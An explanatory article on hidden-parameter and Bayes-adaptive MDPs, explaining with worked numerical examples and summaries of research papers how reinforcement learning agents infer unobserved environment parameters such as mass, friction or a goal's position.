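# Hidden-Parameter and Bayes-Adaptive MDPs: How Reinforcement Learning Agents Infer Unseen Features of a New Environment

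## Why is one policy not enough when environments differ in hidden ways?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Much of the theory assumes that the agent stays in one environment whose rules never change. But real agents often encounter a series of similar environments that differ in something they can't see, such as the friction of a floor, the mass of a load, or how a patient's body responds to a drug. Two mathematical models cover this situation. A hidden-parameter MDP describes a family of environments by a few unobserved numbers, and a Bayes-adaptive MDP describes how to act well while those numbers are still uncertain.

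### The Markov decision process

Both models extend the Markov decision process, or MDP, which is the standard description of a single environment. At each step the agent observes a state s (for a robot arm, the joint angles and how fast they are turning) and takes an action a (a torque at one of the joints). A reward r and a next state s′ follow. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state; "dynamics" is another word for the same thing. The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the return is the reward added up along the way, with later rewards counting for less:

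return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which gives the agent a slight reason to reach it sooner. An MDP is the list (S, A, T, R, γ), where S and A are the sets of states and actions. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

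"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent in an MDP can therefore ignore its past without doing any worse. This no longer holds when the agent cannot observe something relevant.

### Three ways to handle an unfamiliar bat

*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013), which introduced the hidden-parameter model, opens with an agent that has to swing bats of different weights and lengths. Suppose a robot picks up a bat whose length and mass it cannot measure. While it holds that bat, it faces an ordinary MDP, so each bat makes one environment. The joint angles and speeds don't show which bat the robot is holding, but the same torque from the same position swings one bat quickly and another slowly. The current state therefore leaves out information that matters, and the robot can get some of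 the missing information from how the bat responded to a push over the last few steps.

The simplest response is to ignore the difference: train one policy on many bats and keep whichever does best on average. Roboticists do this in simulation under the name domain randomisation, where the simulator draws new masses, frictions and delays as training goes on. Write θ for the hidden parameter (here, length and mass) and p(θ) for its distribution across bats. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

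J(π) = average over θ ~ p(θ) of the expected return of π in environment θ.

*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this objective scores a policy by its average return across the family of environments, not by its return in any single one.

Training a policy across varied environments works better than training it in just one. *GzDRL* (2026), a paper on a robot simulation toolkit, compares two policies for balancing a pendulum on a quadrotor. One trained with fixed physical parameters, and the other trained while the mass, inertia and motor response times varied by up to 10% in either direction. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the policy trained with variation scored 643 on average and the one trained without it scored 440. Scores varied widely for both policies, and if the reported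 margins of 232 and 176 are standard deviations, the two ranges overlap a good deal. Still, the gap between the averages is large for so small a variation in the parameters.

A policy that has to serve very different dynamics may settle on actions that are safe across the whole range, and so act cautiously even on the robot it was designed for, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026). *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three training ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in tracking a commanded forward speed was 0.20 m/s with a tuned range, 0.27 m/s with a wide one, and 0.35 m/s with a narrow one. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly differed between the three. The width of the range therefore needs tuning, because a wider range is not always better.

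Sometimes a single policy is enough. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris give the example of cartpole, a standard test in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. Changing the pole's mass and length changes how it falls, but if it falls left the cart should still go left. In the acrobot, however, a double pendulum that has to swing itself up from one powered joint, a policy learned for one pair of masses generally does badly with another. A single policy falls short when the best action changes with the hidden parameter, and dynamics can vary a lot without that happening.

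The second response is to treat every bat as new and learn a policy for it from scratch. Each policy then doesn't have to compromise between bats, and in the long run it can be as good as its bat allows. But the robot throws away everything it learned from earlier bats and has to relearn how bats behave in general, which may take hours of bad swings. A patient treated this way would go through months of bad prescriptions.

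The third response is to infer what differs and adjust. The robot already knows from earlier bats how length and mass affect a swing, so it only has to work out the length and mass of the bat it is holding now. Killian, Konidaris and colleagues (2017), in *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, tested this approach against both alternatives in three simulated domains. Their "average" competitor differed slightly from domain randomisation in that it fitted one transition function to the pooled data from all environments and learned a policy from that function.

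Their first domain is a small navigation task with two kinds of environment. The direction controls in one kind are the reverse of those in the other, and the wall and the wind differ too. A model that averaged the two did poorly because, wind aside, the mean of "North moves up" and "North moves down" is that North moves nowhere. A model learned from scratch was too inaccurate after one episode to support a good policy. A learner without a model showed no improvement in its first 10 episodes, though it eventually learned the task. The agent that inferred the hidden parameter outperformed all of them after a single exploratory episode.

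The ranking was different in a simulation of HIV treatment, which had six blood markers as the state, four treatment options as the actions and 22 hidden parameters for the patient's physiology. A model built from scratch did worst, because one episode was far too little data, while the average model did better and inference did better still. So an average model is a reasonable fallback when environments are broadly alike, but a terrible one when they call for opposite actions. The comparison slightly favors inference, because the agent started with data from related environments (in the navigation task, one example of each kind), and the new environment was of a kind it had already seen.

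On the acrobot, inference made learning faster but did not produce a better final policy. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris found that, averaged over 16 combinations of masses, their agent was near-optimal by the fifth episode, while an agent that started from the average model and kept learning needed about 15 episodes.

Adapting to each environment requires data collected beforehand from a variety of environments. The agent also has to spend part of each episode identifying its environment, and during that time it cannot act as well as an agent that already knew. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, measure this loss as regret, the reward an agent gives up compared with one that knows its environment from the start. Some loss is certain in every episode until the agent identifies its environment, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes,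 however good the agent's models become. Hallak and colleagues suggest planning for the worst case over all the environments if episodes are too short for identification, but that plan is itself hard to compute.

The hidden parameter also has to make a visible difference. In *Ada-Diffuser*, Feng, Ge and colleagues (2026) varied the wind on a simulated running robot. When the wind fluctuated only slightly, the robot's movements under different winds were nearly indistinguishable, and a planner lost little by ignoring the wind. When an agent cannot infer a parameter, it often does not need to. However, some parameters, such as the location of a hidden goal, can stay invisible for most of an episode and then matter a great deal. In a short 2014 follow-up, *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Konidaris and Doshi-Velez list the favourable conditions: few hidden parameters, dynamics that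 vary smoothly with them, and parameters that the agent can either ignore or identify from the transitions it sees.

Engineers can also combine these responses by measuring what they can, randomising over what remains, and letting the robot infer the rest from its recent history. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) notes that these mechanisms can work together, but that isolating each one's contribution requires matched experiments that remove one part at a time.

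### Prior, belief and Bayes' rule

To infer a hidden parameter the agent needs a way to be partly sure. The usual tool is Bayesian inference, which Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, break into four steps: choose a prior, choose a model of how the observations depend on the hidden quantity, observe something, and update. The prior is the distribution over hidden parameters before any experience. The belief, written b(θ), is that distribution after the update. When the evidence is a transition from s to s′ under action a, Bayes' rule reads

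new b(θ) = b(θ) × T(s′ | s, a, θ) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all values of θ).

Each candidate gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted what happened.

In an example with invented numbers, there are only two kinds of bat, and from past experience the robot expects a light one 70% of the time and a heavy one 30%. When given a small test push, a light bat moves fast 80% of the time and slowly 20%, while a heavy bat moves fast 20% of the time and slowly 80%. The robot pushes the bat, and it moves slowly. The product for "heavy" is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and for "light" it is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Dividing 0.24 by their sum, 0.38, gives a 63% belief that the bat is heavy. If the robot pushes again and the noise is independent of the first push, a slow movement raises that belief to 87%, and a fast one returns it to the original 30%.

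Suppose a swing suited to the bat earns 10 points, a swing suited to the other bat earns 2, and a careful swing earns 8 with either. Before any push, the light-bat swing is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 on average, so a policy that ignores the evidence should swing carefully every time and earn 8. Domain randomisation produces the same kind of caution. A robot that updates its belief about the bat can do better. After one slow push, the heavy-bat swing is worth only about 7.1, so the careful swing is still best. After two slow pushes, the heavy-bat swing is worth 9.0, so the robot should switch to it.

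If the robot pushes once before the swing, it sees a fast response 62% of the time, after which the light-bat swing is worth 9.2. Otherwise it chooses the careful option, which is worth 8. The average is about 8.8, so a push is worth making if it reduces the reward by less than three quarters of a point, even though it hits nothing. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration, acting to gain information, and exploitation, acting on the information already available.

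Strictly speaking, the robot in this example still follows a single policy, but that policy depends on its belief as well as the current state. A single policy that depends only on the current state is not enough.

Real problems rarely come with only two hypotheses and a known T, so researchers use other methods, and describing them takes a few more terms. A latent embedding is a learned vector that stands in for the hidden parameter but need not equal it or have the same number of dimensions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution q is from another, p, as the sum of q × log(q/p) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two are identical, and about 0.71 (with natural logarithms) between the robot's belief after two slow pushes and its prior. Feng and colleagues, like many others, add a KL term to the training loss to keep the inferred belief close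 to the prior unless there is good evidence for moving away from it.

Meta-training means training across many environments so that the agent adapts quickly to a new one. A test is in-distribution if the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments, and out-of-distribution otherwise. If the robot trained on bats of 0.5 to 1.5 kg, an unfamiliar 1.2 kg bat drawn from that range is an in-distribution test, and a 3 kg sledgehammer is out-of-distribution. The distinction matters even for a single averaged policy, which *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) expects to perform in a new environment provided that the training range covers that environment's true parameters.

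### How the models relate

The partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is the most general of the related models. The agent receives observations that depend on the state without fully revealing it, and the hidden part of the state may change at every step. The agent can keep a belief over the hidden state and update it by Bayes' rule, but Murphy calls exact computation of the belief and the optimal policy "wildly intractable". Old observations also become less informative as the hidden state changes.

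A contextual MDP is narrower. Hallak and colleagues define it as a function that assigns an MDP to each value of a context, with the same states and actions in every MDP. Their example is a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device. The context may be visible or hidden, though Murphy's definition requires it to be hidden. If it is visible and has only a few values, the agent can learn a separate model for each. Adding the context to the state would give a single large MDP, but its parts would have no transitions between them, because a visitor's age does not change during a visit.

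A hidden-parameter MDP is a contextual MDP in which the context, θ, stays fixed for the episode and the agent never observes it. It also includes a prior over contexts, which Hallak and colleagues chose not to assume. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris note two ways in which this is stricter than a POMDP. Each value of θ gives an MDP that the agent could solve separately, and because θ doesn't change during the episode, every transition is evidence about the same unknown.

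A Bayes-adaptive MDP adds the agent's belief to the state. For example, a robot that is 63% sure its bat is heavy is in a different state from one that holds its bat at the same angle but is 87% sure. When planning, the robot can therefore take into account how a test push would change its belief.

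## What is a hidden-parameter MDP, and how is one learned from data?

A hidden-parameter MDP describes a whole family of environments with one transition function. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris define it as a list of seven items:

(S, A, Θ, T, R, γ, P_Θ)

The states S, actions A, reward function R and discount factor γ mean the same as in an ordinary MDP, and every environment in the family shares them. Θ is the set of values the hidden parameter can take, and P_Θ is the prior over those values. The transition function T(s′ | s, a, θ) gives the probability of the next state when the hidden parameter is θ.

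The definition assumes that a limited number of parameters, θ, completely determines the dynamics, so two bats with the same length and mass respond in the same way to every push. It also assumes that θ stays constant until the next environment begins and that the agent knows when that happens. Otherwise, the agent would combine evidence from two bats and could end up with an estimate that fits neither.

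The definition doesn't specify how θ changes the dynamics. An engineer can sometimes derive this from physics, such as how a cup holding a given volume of liquid responds to a force. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris expect such equations to be brittle in most situations because deriving them takes too many simplifications, so they learn the effect of θ from data. This is difficult because the training data come from several environments and don't include θ for any of them. For example, the transitions are grouped by bat, but each bat's length and weight are missing. The learner therefore has to come up with numbers of its own, called the latent embedding, to tell the bats apart.

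### Building the dynamics from shared pieces

The 2013 model builds the dynamics of every environment from the same pieces, mixed in different proportions. Take one variable of the state, such as the speed of a joint, and call it s_d. When the agent takes action a in environment b, the model predicts

change in s_d = Σₖ z_kad × w_kb × f_kad(s) + noise.

Each basis function f_kad takes the current state and returns one possible contribution to the change. These functions are the same in every environment. The weight w_kb scales that contribution for environment b. Only the weights differ between environments, so the list of weights for b is its latent embedding. The filter z_kad is either 0 or 1, and a 0 removes a contribution that is irrelevant to the variable and action in question. For example, a heavier pole changes how a cart accelerates, but the cart's next position follows from its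 current position and speed, whatever the pole weighs.

One basis function has a weight of 1 in every environment and a filter that is always on. It represents the average dynamics of the family, and the others describe departures from that average.

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris didn't want to specify the shape or number of the basis functions. They modeled the shape with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over continuous functions. Given a function's values at some points, a Gaussian process predicts its values elsewhere and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. They modeled the number with an Indian buffet process, a prior over tables of zeros and ones that can have any number of columns but in which only a few columns get much use. The model has infinitely many factors available in principle, but a finite number is enough because data from 10 environments can't contain more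 than 10 different transition functions.

Exact calculation with a Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix with one row for every data point, which soon takes too much computation as the data grow. The 2013 model therefore stores each basis function as a list of its values at selected states, called support points (750 for cartpole and 1,000 for the acrobot). For each training environment, a separate Gaussian process first estimates how the state would have changed at every support point. A procedure called Gibbs sampling then redraws the basis functions, the weights and the filter in turn, holding the other two fixed each time. It repeats this cycle hundreds of times until the three are consistent with one another.

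### Updating the belief in a new environment

When the agent enters a new environment, the basis functions and the filter stay as they are and only the weights are unknown. Because the prediction is a weighted sum with Gaussian noise, a Gaussian belief over the weights remains Gaussian after every observation, and Bayes' rule reduces to two additions. The agent stores its belief as P, the inverse of the covariance matrix, which grows as the belief narrows, and h, which is P multiplied by the mean. After each transition it computes

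h ← h + FᵀΣ⁻¹Δ

P ← P + FᵀΣ⁻¹F

Here Δ is the change in the state, F holds the values of the basis functions at the current state for the chosen action, and Σ is the covariance of the noise. The contribution of the average dynamics, whose weight is already known, must first be subtracted from Δ. The new mean is P⁻¹h.

With one weight, this is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose the robot pushes a bat with torque a and the bat's speed changes by

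Δ = w × a + noise,

where w is larger for a lighter bat. In this invented example the prior for w has mean 1 and variance 0.25, and the noise has variance 0.04. F is then just a. The robot starts with P = 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 and h = 4 × 1 = 4. It pushes with a = 1 and sees Δ = 1.6, which adds 1.6 ÷ 0.04 = 40 to h and 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 to P.

| Step | h | P | Mean of w | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
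| Prior | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Push with a = 1, Δ = 1.6 | 44 | 29 | 1.52 | 0.19 |
| Push with a = 1, Δ = 1.4 | 79 | 54 | 1.46 | 0.14 |
| No push (a = 0) | 79 | 54 | 1.46 | 0.14 |

The first push moves the estimate most of the way from 1 to 1.6, because the measurement is much more precise than the prior. The second push moves the estimate back slightly and narrows the belief further. If the robot doesn't push, it learns nothing, since a bat at rest looks the same whatever it weighs. A harder push is more informative. With a = 2, the first push would have added 100 to P instead of 25 and cut the standard deviation to 0.10.

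Δ does not appear in the update for P, so before a push the robot can calculate how much that push would narrow its belief. Deciding whether the narrower belief justifies making the push is the problem of Bayes-optimal exploration. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris leave this problem aside because solving it exactly is PSPACE-complete, meaning that no known method can solve large instances exactly in reasonable time. Their agent plans as if the mean of its belief were the true value. It also treats the basis functions as exactly known, although they are only estimated from the training data. Including that uncertainty would keep the update Gaussian but make it slower.

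### What the 2013 model found

Cartpole is a poor test of control because the best policy hardly depends on the pole's mass and length, but its equations are known, so it is useful for interpreting the learned factors. The training data came from seven settings of mass and length, one of which appears twice in the published list. For each of 25 combinations of mass and length, the agent then inferred the weights from 50 transitions and predicted 50 others.

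All five runs of the sampler produced four factors, one of which was the average dynamics. The model correctly used only that factor to predict the cart's position and the pole's angle, since neither depends directly on the mass or length. A second factor affected both the cart's speed and the pole's angular speed. Its weight rose with both mass and length, which makes sense because the equations of motion contain many terms in which mass multiplies length. A third factor affected only the cart's speed and tracked the mass alone. The fourth also affected only the cart's speed and tended to be higher at extreme lengths. It varied the most, and Doshi-Velez and Konidaris suggest that it corrected for more complicated nonlinear effects.

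The embedding therefore used three varying weights to represent two physical parameters, the pole's mass and length. It was a usable description of the pole, although the weights were not themselves the values of mass and length.

The model also predicted changes in the pole's angular speed more accurately. Its mean squared error was about a sixth of that of a single Gaussian process fitted to the pooled data, and about a fifteenth of the error from learning from the 50 new transitions alone. For the cart's position, where the hidden parameters don't matter, the model and the single Gaussian process did equally well.

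On the acrobot, the average model's squared errors on the two angular speeds were about twice those of the model with inferred weights. Such errors matter a lot in this task because they make the agent expect to swing up sooner than it physically can. This helps explain why the agent that inferred its weights needed far fewer episodes than the one that started from the average model. The agent that inferred its weights was close to optimal by the second episode. The test was fairly easy, though, because half of the 16 mass combinations had also supplied the training data and the other half lay within the same range.

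In the 2016 version of the paper, Doshi-Velez and Konidaris added the harder problem of keeping a simulated bicycle upright while random shifts disturb its balance. The bicycle's height and mass varied. The agent that inferred its weights reached near-optimal performance almost 150 episodes before the one that started from the average model, and both learned much faster than an agent starting from scratch. Even so, the agent that inferred its weights needed far more practice than on the acrobot, so knowing the dynamics well did not make the policy quick to learn.

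### Putting the embedding inside a neural network

Killian and colleagues replaced most of this model four years later. Their main objection was that the old model kept its uncertainty about the weights separate from the state, which they call a "critical flaw" in a short companion paper. It applied one belief about the weights, with one width, in every state. But a robot that has explored only the left half of a room should be less sure of what will happen on the right.

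The 2013 method also restricted the training data, because it needed an estimate of the dynamics at every support point in every training environment. The agent therefore had to try the same actions in the same states in each one. This is possible with robots, which can be moved to identical positions, but not with patients, because a doctor can't give them identical illnesses. The method also predicted each state variable separately, so it missed any connection between them.

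The weighted sum can also be a limitation. For example, if a patch of ice begins at an unknown point on a track, the dynamics follow one rule before that point and another after it. A sum of fixed basis functions can represent this for a few known starting points, but it needs more functions for each additional possible starting point. A neural network that takes the starting point as an input only has to learn to compare it with the agent's position.

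Killian and colleagues therefore feed the embedding into the network along with the state and action:

s′ = network(s, a, w) + noise

The newer model is a Bayesian neural network, in which each connection has a probability distribution instead of a single number, so each prediction includes a measure of uncertainty. It predicts all the state variables together. Unlike the old model, it can distinguish areas the agent has often explored in the current kind of environment from areas it has visited only in another kind. After training on two kinds of environment in the navigation task, the network's uncertainty when predicting for one kind was three times as large in an area visited only in the other.

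In a new environment, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It draws an embedding from the prior.
2. It acts for one whole exploratory episode and stores the transitions.
3. It holds the network fixed and adjusts the embedding until the predictions fit those transitions better.
4. It holds the embedding fixed and makes a small adjustment to the network. It then alternates between adjusting the embedding and adjusting the network.
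5. It uses the network as a simulator, runs 500 imaginary episodes in it, and trains a policy on them.

Alternating between updates to the embedding and the network is delicate because both can account for the same data. If the network changes too fast, its weights fit the peculiarities of the new environment, and its predictions stop depending on the embedding. If the embedding changes too fast, the predictions stop depending on the state. Killian and colleagues got the best results from small updates to both. The agent has to use gradient descent instead of the two-line update, although a later method, GLiBRL, returns to a linear form.

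The network trained much faster than the Gaussian process, taking a little over 8 hours for 300 episodes of the navigation task compared with close to 70. The network's time per episode stayed level, while the Gaussian process took longer as data accumulated. Killian and colleagues had altered the 2013 model's Gaussian process to take the embedding and action as inputs, which raised the number of inputs from 2 to 11, so the comparison isn't quite with the original model. They also acknowledge a large literature on faster Gaussian processes that they didn't use.

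To test how much the nonlinear form itself helped, they built a comparison model that used a neural network for the basis functions but combined them linearly, as in 2013. In the navigation task, this linear model also adapted quickly and learned a good policy, though a less consistent one than the nonlinear model's. The task is a weak illustration of what a linear model cannot represent, because two basis functions could in principle store two kinds of environment exactly. On the acrobot, the linear model needed one more episode than the nonlinear one.

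The difference was clearer in the simulated HIV patients, where the linear model did better than the average model but worse than the full network. The simulation's 22 hidden parameters include the rates at which the virus infects cells and at which infected cells die. For each new patient, the simulator added random noise to every parameter, and Killian and colleagues discarded patients whose simulated behavior was physically unrealistic. The network learned from 500 episodes for each of five patients and described each patient with an embedding of five numbers.

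A small embedding, together with some retraining of the network, was enough to find a good treatment policy for a new simulated patient. This does not show that the 22 physiological parameters reduce to five. The training data included only five patients, so even a single number would be enough to tell them apart, and Killian and colleagues used five numbers in all three of their domains, including the navigation task with its one binary parameter.

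The single exploratory episode also takes a long time for the patient. Each episode in this simulation has 200 decisions, one every five days, so the patient is treated for 1,000 days before the agent has a policy suited to them.

### Fitting only the embedding

Yang, Zha and colleagues (2019) point out in *Single Episode Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that a real patient's whole hospital stay may be one episode, with no later episode in which the agent can use what it has learned. They also object to how much computing the 2017 method requires in a new environment, where it has to retrain the network and then learn a policy from hundreds of imaginary episodes.

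*Direct Policy Transfer via Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Yao, Killian, Konidaris and Doshi-Velez, 2018) had already removed most of that computation. In its method, the network stays fixed in a new environment and the agent fits only the embedding. The policy takes the embedding and the state as inputs, so its behavior changes with the embedding. According to Yang and colleagues, Yao and colleagues trained this policy by first finding an optimal policy for each training environment and then training a single policy to imitate them all.

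Yang and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, see several weaknesses in this one. The imitating policy learns only from states that an optimal policy visits, paired with good embeddings, so it may behave badly when the agent strays from those states or the estimate is poor. Training a separate policy for every environment is also inefficient, particularly as the agent never uses those policies afterwards. They also object that the agent has no estimate at the start of an episode and has to use a placeholder. If the placeholder leads it to act in a way that never reveals the hidden parameter, the estimate may not improve. The robot in the worked example would have this problem if its initial policy were to leave the bat alone.

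Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2018) give a clearer test of fitting only the embedding in *Efficient transfer learning and online adaptation with latent variable models*. They used versions of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with gravity tilted forwards or backwards so the robot was in effect running up or down a slope. They trained at five angles between −12° and 12° and tested at six others. Four of the test angles lay between the training angles, and the other two, −15° and 15°, lay outside that range.

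They used an ensemble instead of a Bayesian neural network. An ensemble is a handful of ordinary networks whose disagreement indicates how uncertain the prediction is. In a new environment, the ensemble stayed fixed. After every step, the agent adjusted its belief about a two-number embedding to fit the latest transition, then used that belief as the prior for the next step. The agent could therefore discard old transitions, as in the 2013 update, but each step now took 60 rounds of gradient descent.

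During training, this agent learned faster than separate agents that each specialised in one angle, and did at least as well as them overall. The specialists narrowed the gap as they collected more data. The agent was not given the angles, but one of its two embedding numbers ordered the environments correctly by angle. That number also placed the two steepest test slopes outside the range of the training slopes. The agent recognised these environments as unusual more easily than it acted well in them, scoring little better there than a "generalist", an ensemble trained on the same data without an embedding.

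Perez and colleagues also switched the gravity from −6° to 6° halfway through an episode, which breaks the assumption that θ stays constant. Their agent still did better than the generalist. The exact 2013 update would adapt slowly to such a change, because P can only grow. After 100 pushes in the worked example, a new measurement would have a weight of about 1% against the accumulated evidence. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris suggest letting the weights drift slowly, or allowing for occasional abrupt changes such as a robot stepping onto a different surface, but they did not test either idea.

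### Separate embeddings for dynamics and goals

All of these models keep the reward function the same in every environment. Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2020), in *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs*, drop that restriction, so that the goal can be hidden as well as the physics. A delivery robot might know neither the weight of its load nor where it should take it. The agent learns one model that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward, and both take an embedding z as an input. Training adjusts the two models and the belief q(z) together to maximise

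average over z ~ q of [log p(s′ | s, a, z) + log p(r | s, a, s′, z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

summed over the observed transitions, except for the KL term, which enters once per environment. The expression is larger when the embedding helps to predict what happened, and smaller when the belief moves away from the prior p(z). In a new environment the agent resets the belief to the prior and maximises the same expression, this time adjusting only q.

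A model can use a single embedding for everything that varies, or separate embeddings for the surroundings, the agent's body and the reward. Separate embeddings have fewer values to learn. If each of these three sources of variation can take 10 values, a single embedding has to learn to represent a sizeable share of the 1,000 combinations, while three separate embeddings have only 30 values to learn between them. However, separating them requires knowing in advance what varies and which training environments share the same surroundings, body or reward. This is easy to arrange in a simulator but harder with recorded data.

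Perez and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a small cartpole experiment. The agent already had the equations of motion and had to infer the strength of its motor, the length of the pole and the position of the goal. When they moved the goal in the fourth episode, only its estimate of the goal's position changed.

The main experiments used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. One of its legs did not work, and it earned reward for moving in a particular direction. The robot had to infer which leg and which direction. Four legs and seven directions give 28 combinations. Perez and colleagues trained on 12 of them, which together included every leg and each of the seven directions, and tested on five others. They kept an eighth direction out of training.

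On new combinations of familiar legs and directions, a single embedding and separate embeddings did equally well. Both outperformed PEARL, which also infers a latent embedding but learns a policy directly rather than a model of the environment. In the new direction, separate embeddings did best. The results on new combinations therefore did not support the arithmetic about combinations, even though it should have applied most directly there. This may be because 28 combinations are too few for it to matter. Perez and colleagues expect a difference to appear with more sources of variation.

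Both versions needed less than a tenth of the training data that PEARL used. Some of that advantage comes from learning a model, since methods that do so generally need less data. The comparison of first-episode performance also somewhat favors the newer method, because Perez and colleagues tuned it to do well in the first three episodes and did not tune PEARL that way. But the embedding was clearly important, since an ensemble trained on all the environments without one did worse than separate ensembles trained on each environment.

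To choose an action, the agent simulates 512 action sequences, keeps the best tenth, generates similar ones, and repeats. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again. Each simulation uses a separate draw from the agent's belief about z, so the agent prefers plans that work across the environments it might be in. But the belief never changes within a simulation, so the agent ignores the value of what an action would reveal, as did the 2013 agent that planned with its mean estimate.

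### Learning from camera images

A robot with a camera receives thousands of pixel values instead of a short list of joint angles and speeds. Most of the pixels have nothing to do with the dynamics, and two images of the same situation can look very different. *Learning Robust State Abstractions for Hidden-Parameter Block MDPs* (Zhang, Sodhani and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to this case, in which the states are hidden, by adding two items to the list of seven: a set of observations X, and a function q that gives the probability of each observation in each state.

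A further assumption, that each observation can come from only one state, avoids the full difficulty of a POMDP. Many different images may show the same arm position, but each image fits only one position, so an encoder can in principle recover the state from the image alone. A single image does not show speed, so in practice an agent may have to treat several successive images as one observation.

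Zhang and colleagues train one encoder that turns images into states and another that turns the label of a training environment (such as "environment 3") into an embedding. A shared network predicts the next state from the encoded state, the action and the embedding. They add a new term to the training loss that pushes the distance between two embeddings towards the difference between the next states the network predicts under each. Environments that behave alike therefore get nearby embeddings, even if they look different. The term measures the difference between predictions with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

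This makes it possible to bound how much an agent loses by using a policy from environment i in environment j:

loss ≤ ε_R + γ(ε_T + ε_θ + ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖) × R_max ÷ (2(1 − γ))

Here ε_R and ε_T measure how much information about rewards and transitions the image encoder loses, ε_θ is the error in the embedding, and R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, each 0.01 of distance between the embeddings adds about 0.5 to the possible loss, out of a largest possible return of 100. The guarantee is useful for close neighbors but almost uninformative once the distance approaches 2. It also relies on the largest difference between two environments over all states and actions, which is infeasible to compute. In training, Zhang and colleagues instead use the average difference over the states that the agent visits, so two environments that differ sharply in some rarely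 visited state could end up with similar embeddings.

They tested the method on five families of simulated robots, changing one physical property in each, such as the mass of a pole or the size of a torso. Each family had eight environments, ordered by that property. The agent trained on the second, third, sixth and seventh. The two in the middle tested interpolation, and the two at the ends tested extrapolation. All methods did worse in the new environments than in the training ones, but their method did best in every family. Without the distance term, embeddings gave no reliable improvement on the running robot with a varying torso.

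These results don't show that the agent can infer a hidden parameter from images, though. The embedding encoder needs the label of a training environment, and a new environment has none, so in these tests the agent used the average of the training embeddings and collected no data to improve on it. The advantage must therefore have come from better representations and a better policy.

Zhang and colleagues tested adaptation separately, on joint positions and speeds instead of images, because the methods they wanted to compare take too long to train on images. They added their distance term to PEARL and allowed 100 steps of experience in each new environment. On a cartpole task and a walking task, the modified version needed less training than the original to reach a target score. In another test, they used transitions from new environments to adjust only the embedding, then had the network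 predict 100 steps ahead. Its errors fell much faster with the distance term than without.

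## What is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and how does its optimal agent behave?

In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, the state includes the agent's belief about the environment, so the agent can calculate the value of an action that narrows this belief, just as it can for an action that moves a robot closer to its goal. The agents in the previous section did not weigh the information an action would provide against the reward it would bring.

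### From slot machines to a general model

The idea goes back to a gambling problem in which a player chooses between two slot machines, one with a known chance of paying out and one with an unknown chance, and later winnings count for less than earlier ones. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey of such problems, credits Richard Bellman with the first Bayesian formulation, in 1956. Bellman proposed solving it by backward recursion, which finds the best choice at the last stage first, then works back one stage at a time.

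*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) uses a version of this problem in which the known machine always pays 0.5, the unknown one pays either 1 or nothing, and γ is 0.95. Suppose the player initially considers every payout rate equally likely, tries the unknown machine once and loses. The estimated payout rate falls to 1/3, which is worse than 0.5, but the player should still try the machine again, because they can keep using it if it turns out to be good and stop if it doesn't. After a second loss the estimate is 1/4, and the player should switch to the known machine.

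The player should then stay there, because the known machine provides no new evidence about the other one. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, proved that this holds for a broad class of ways to discount later winnings. So an optimal player can settle on the worse machine for good. If the unknown machine pays out 90% of the time, the player has a 1% chance of losing the first two tries and never finding out. The policy is still optimal because it does best on average over all the payout rates the player thought possible.

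In 1959 Bellman and Kalaba, in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, extended the approach from slot machines to systems whose state changes. They joined the physical state to an "information pattern", a probability distribution that represents the controller's current beliefs about how the system responds, and wrote one recurrence for the pair. The recurrence was too unwieldy to compute with whole distributions, so they used distributions that a few numbers can describe. In their example, a disturbance of size 0 or 1 hits the system at each step, the two sizes occur with unknown frequencies, and the controller only has to store how many of each have occurred.

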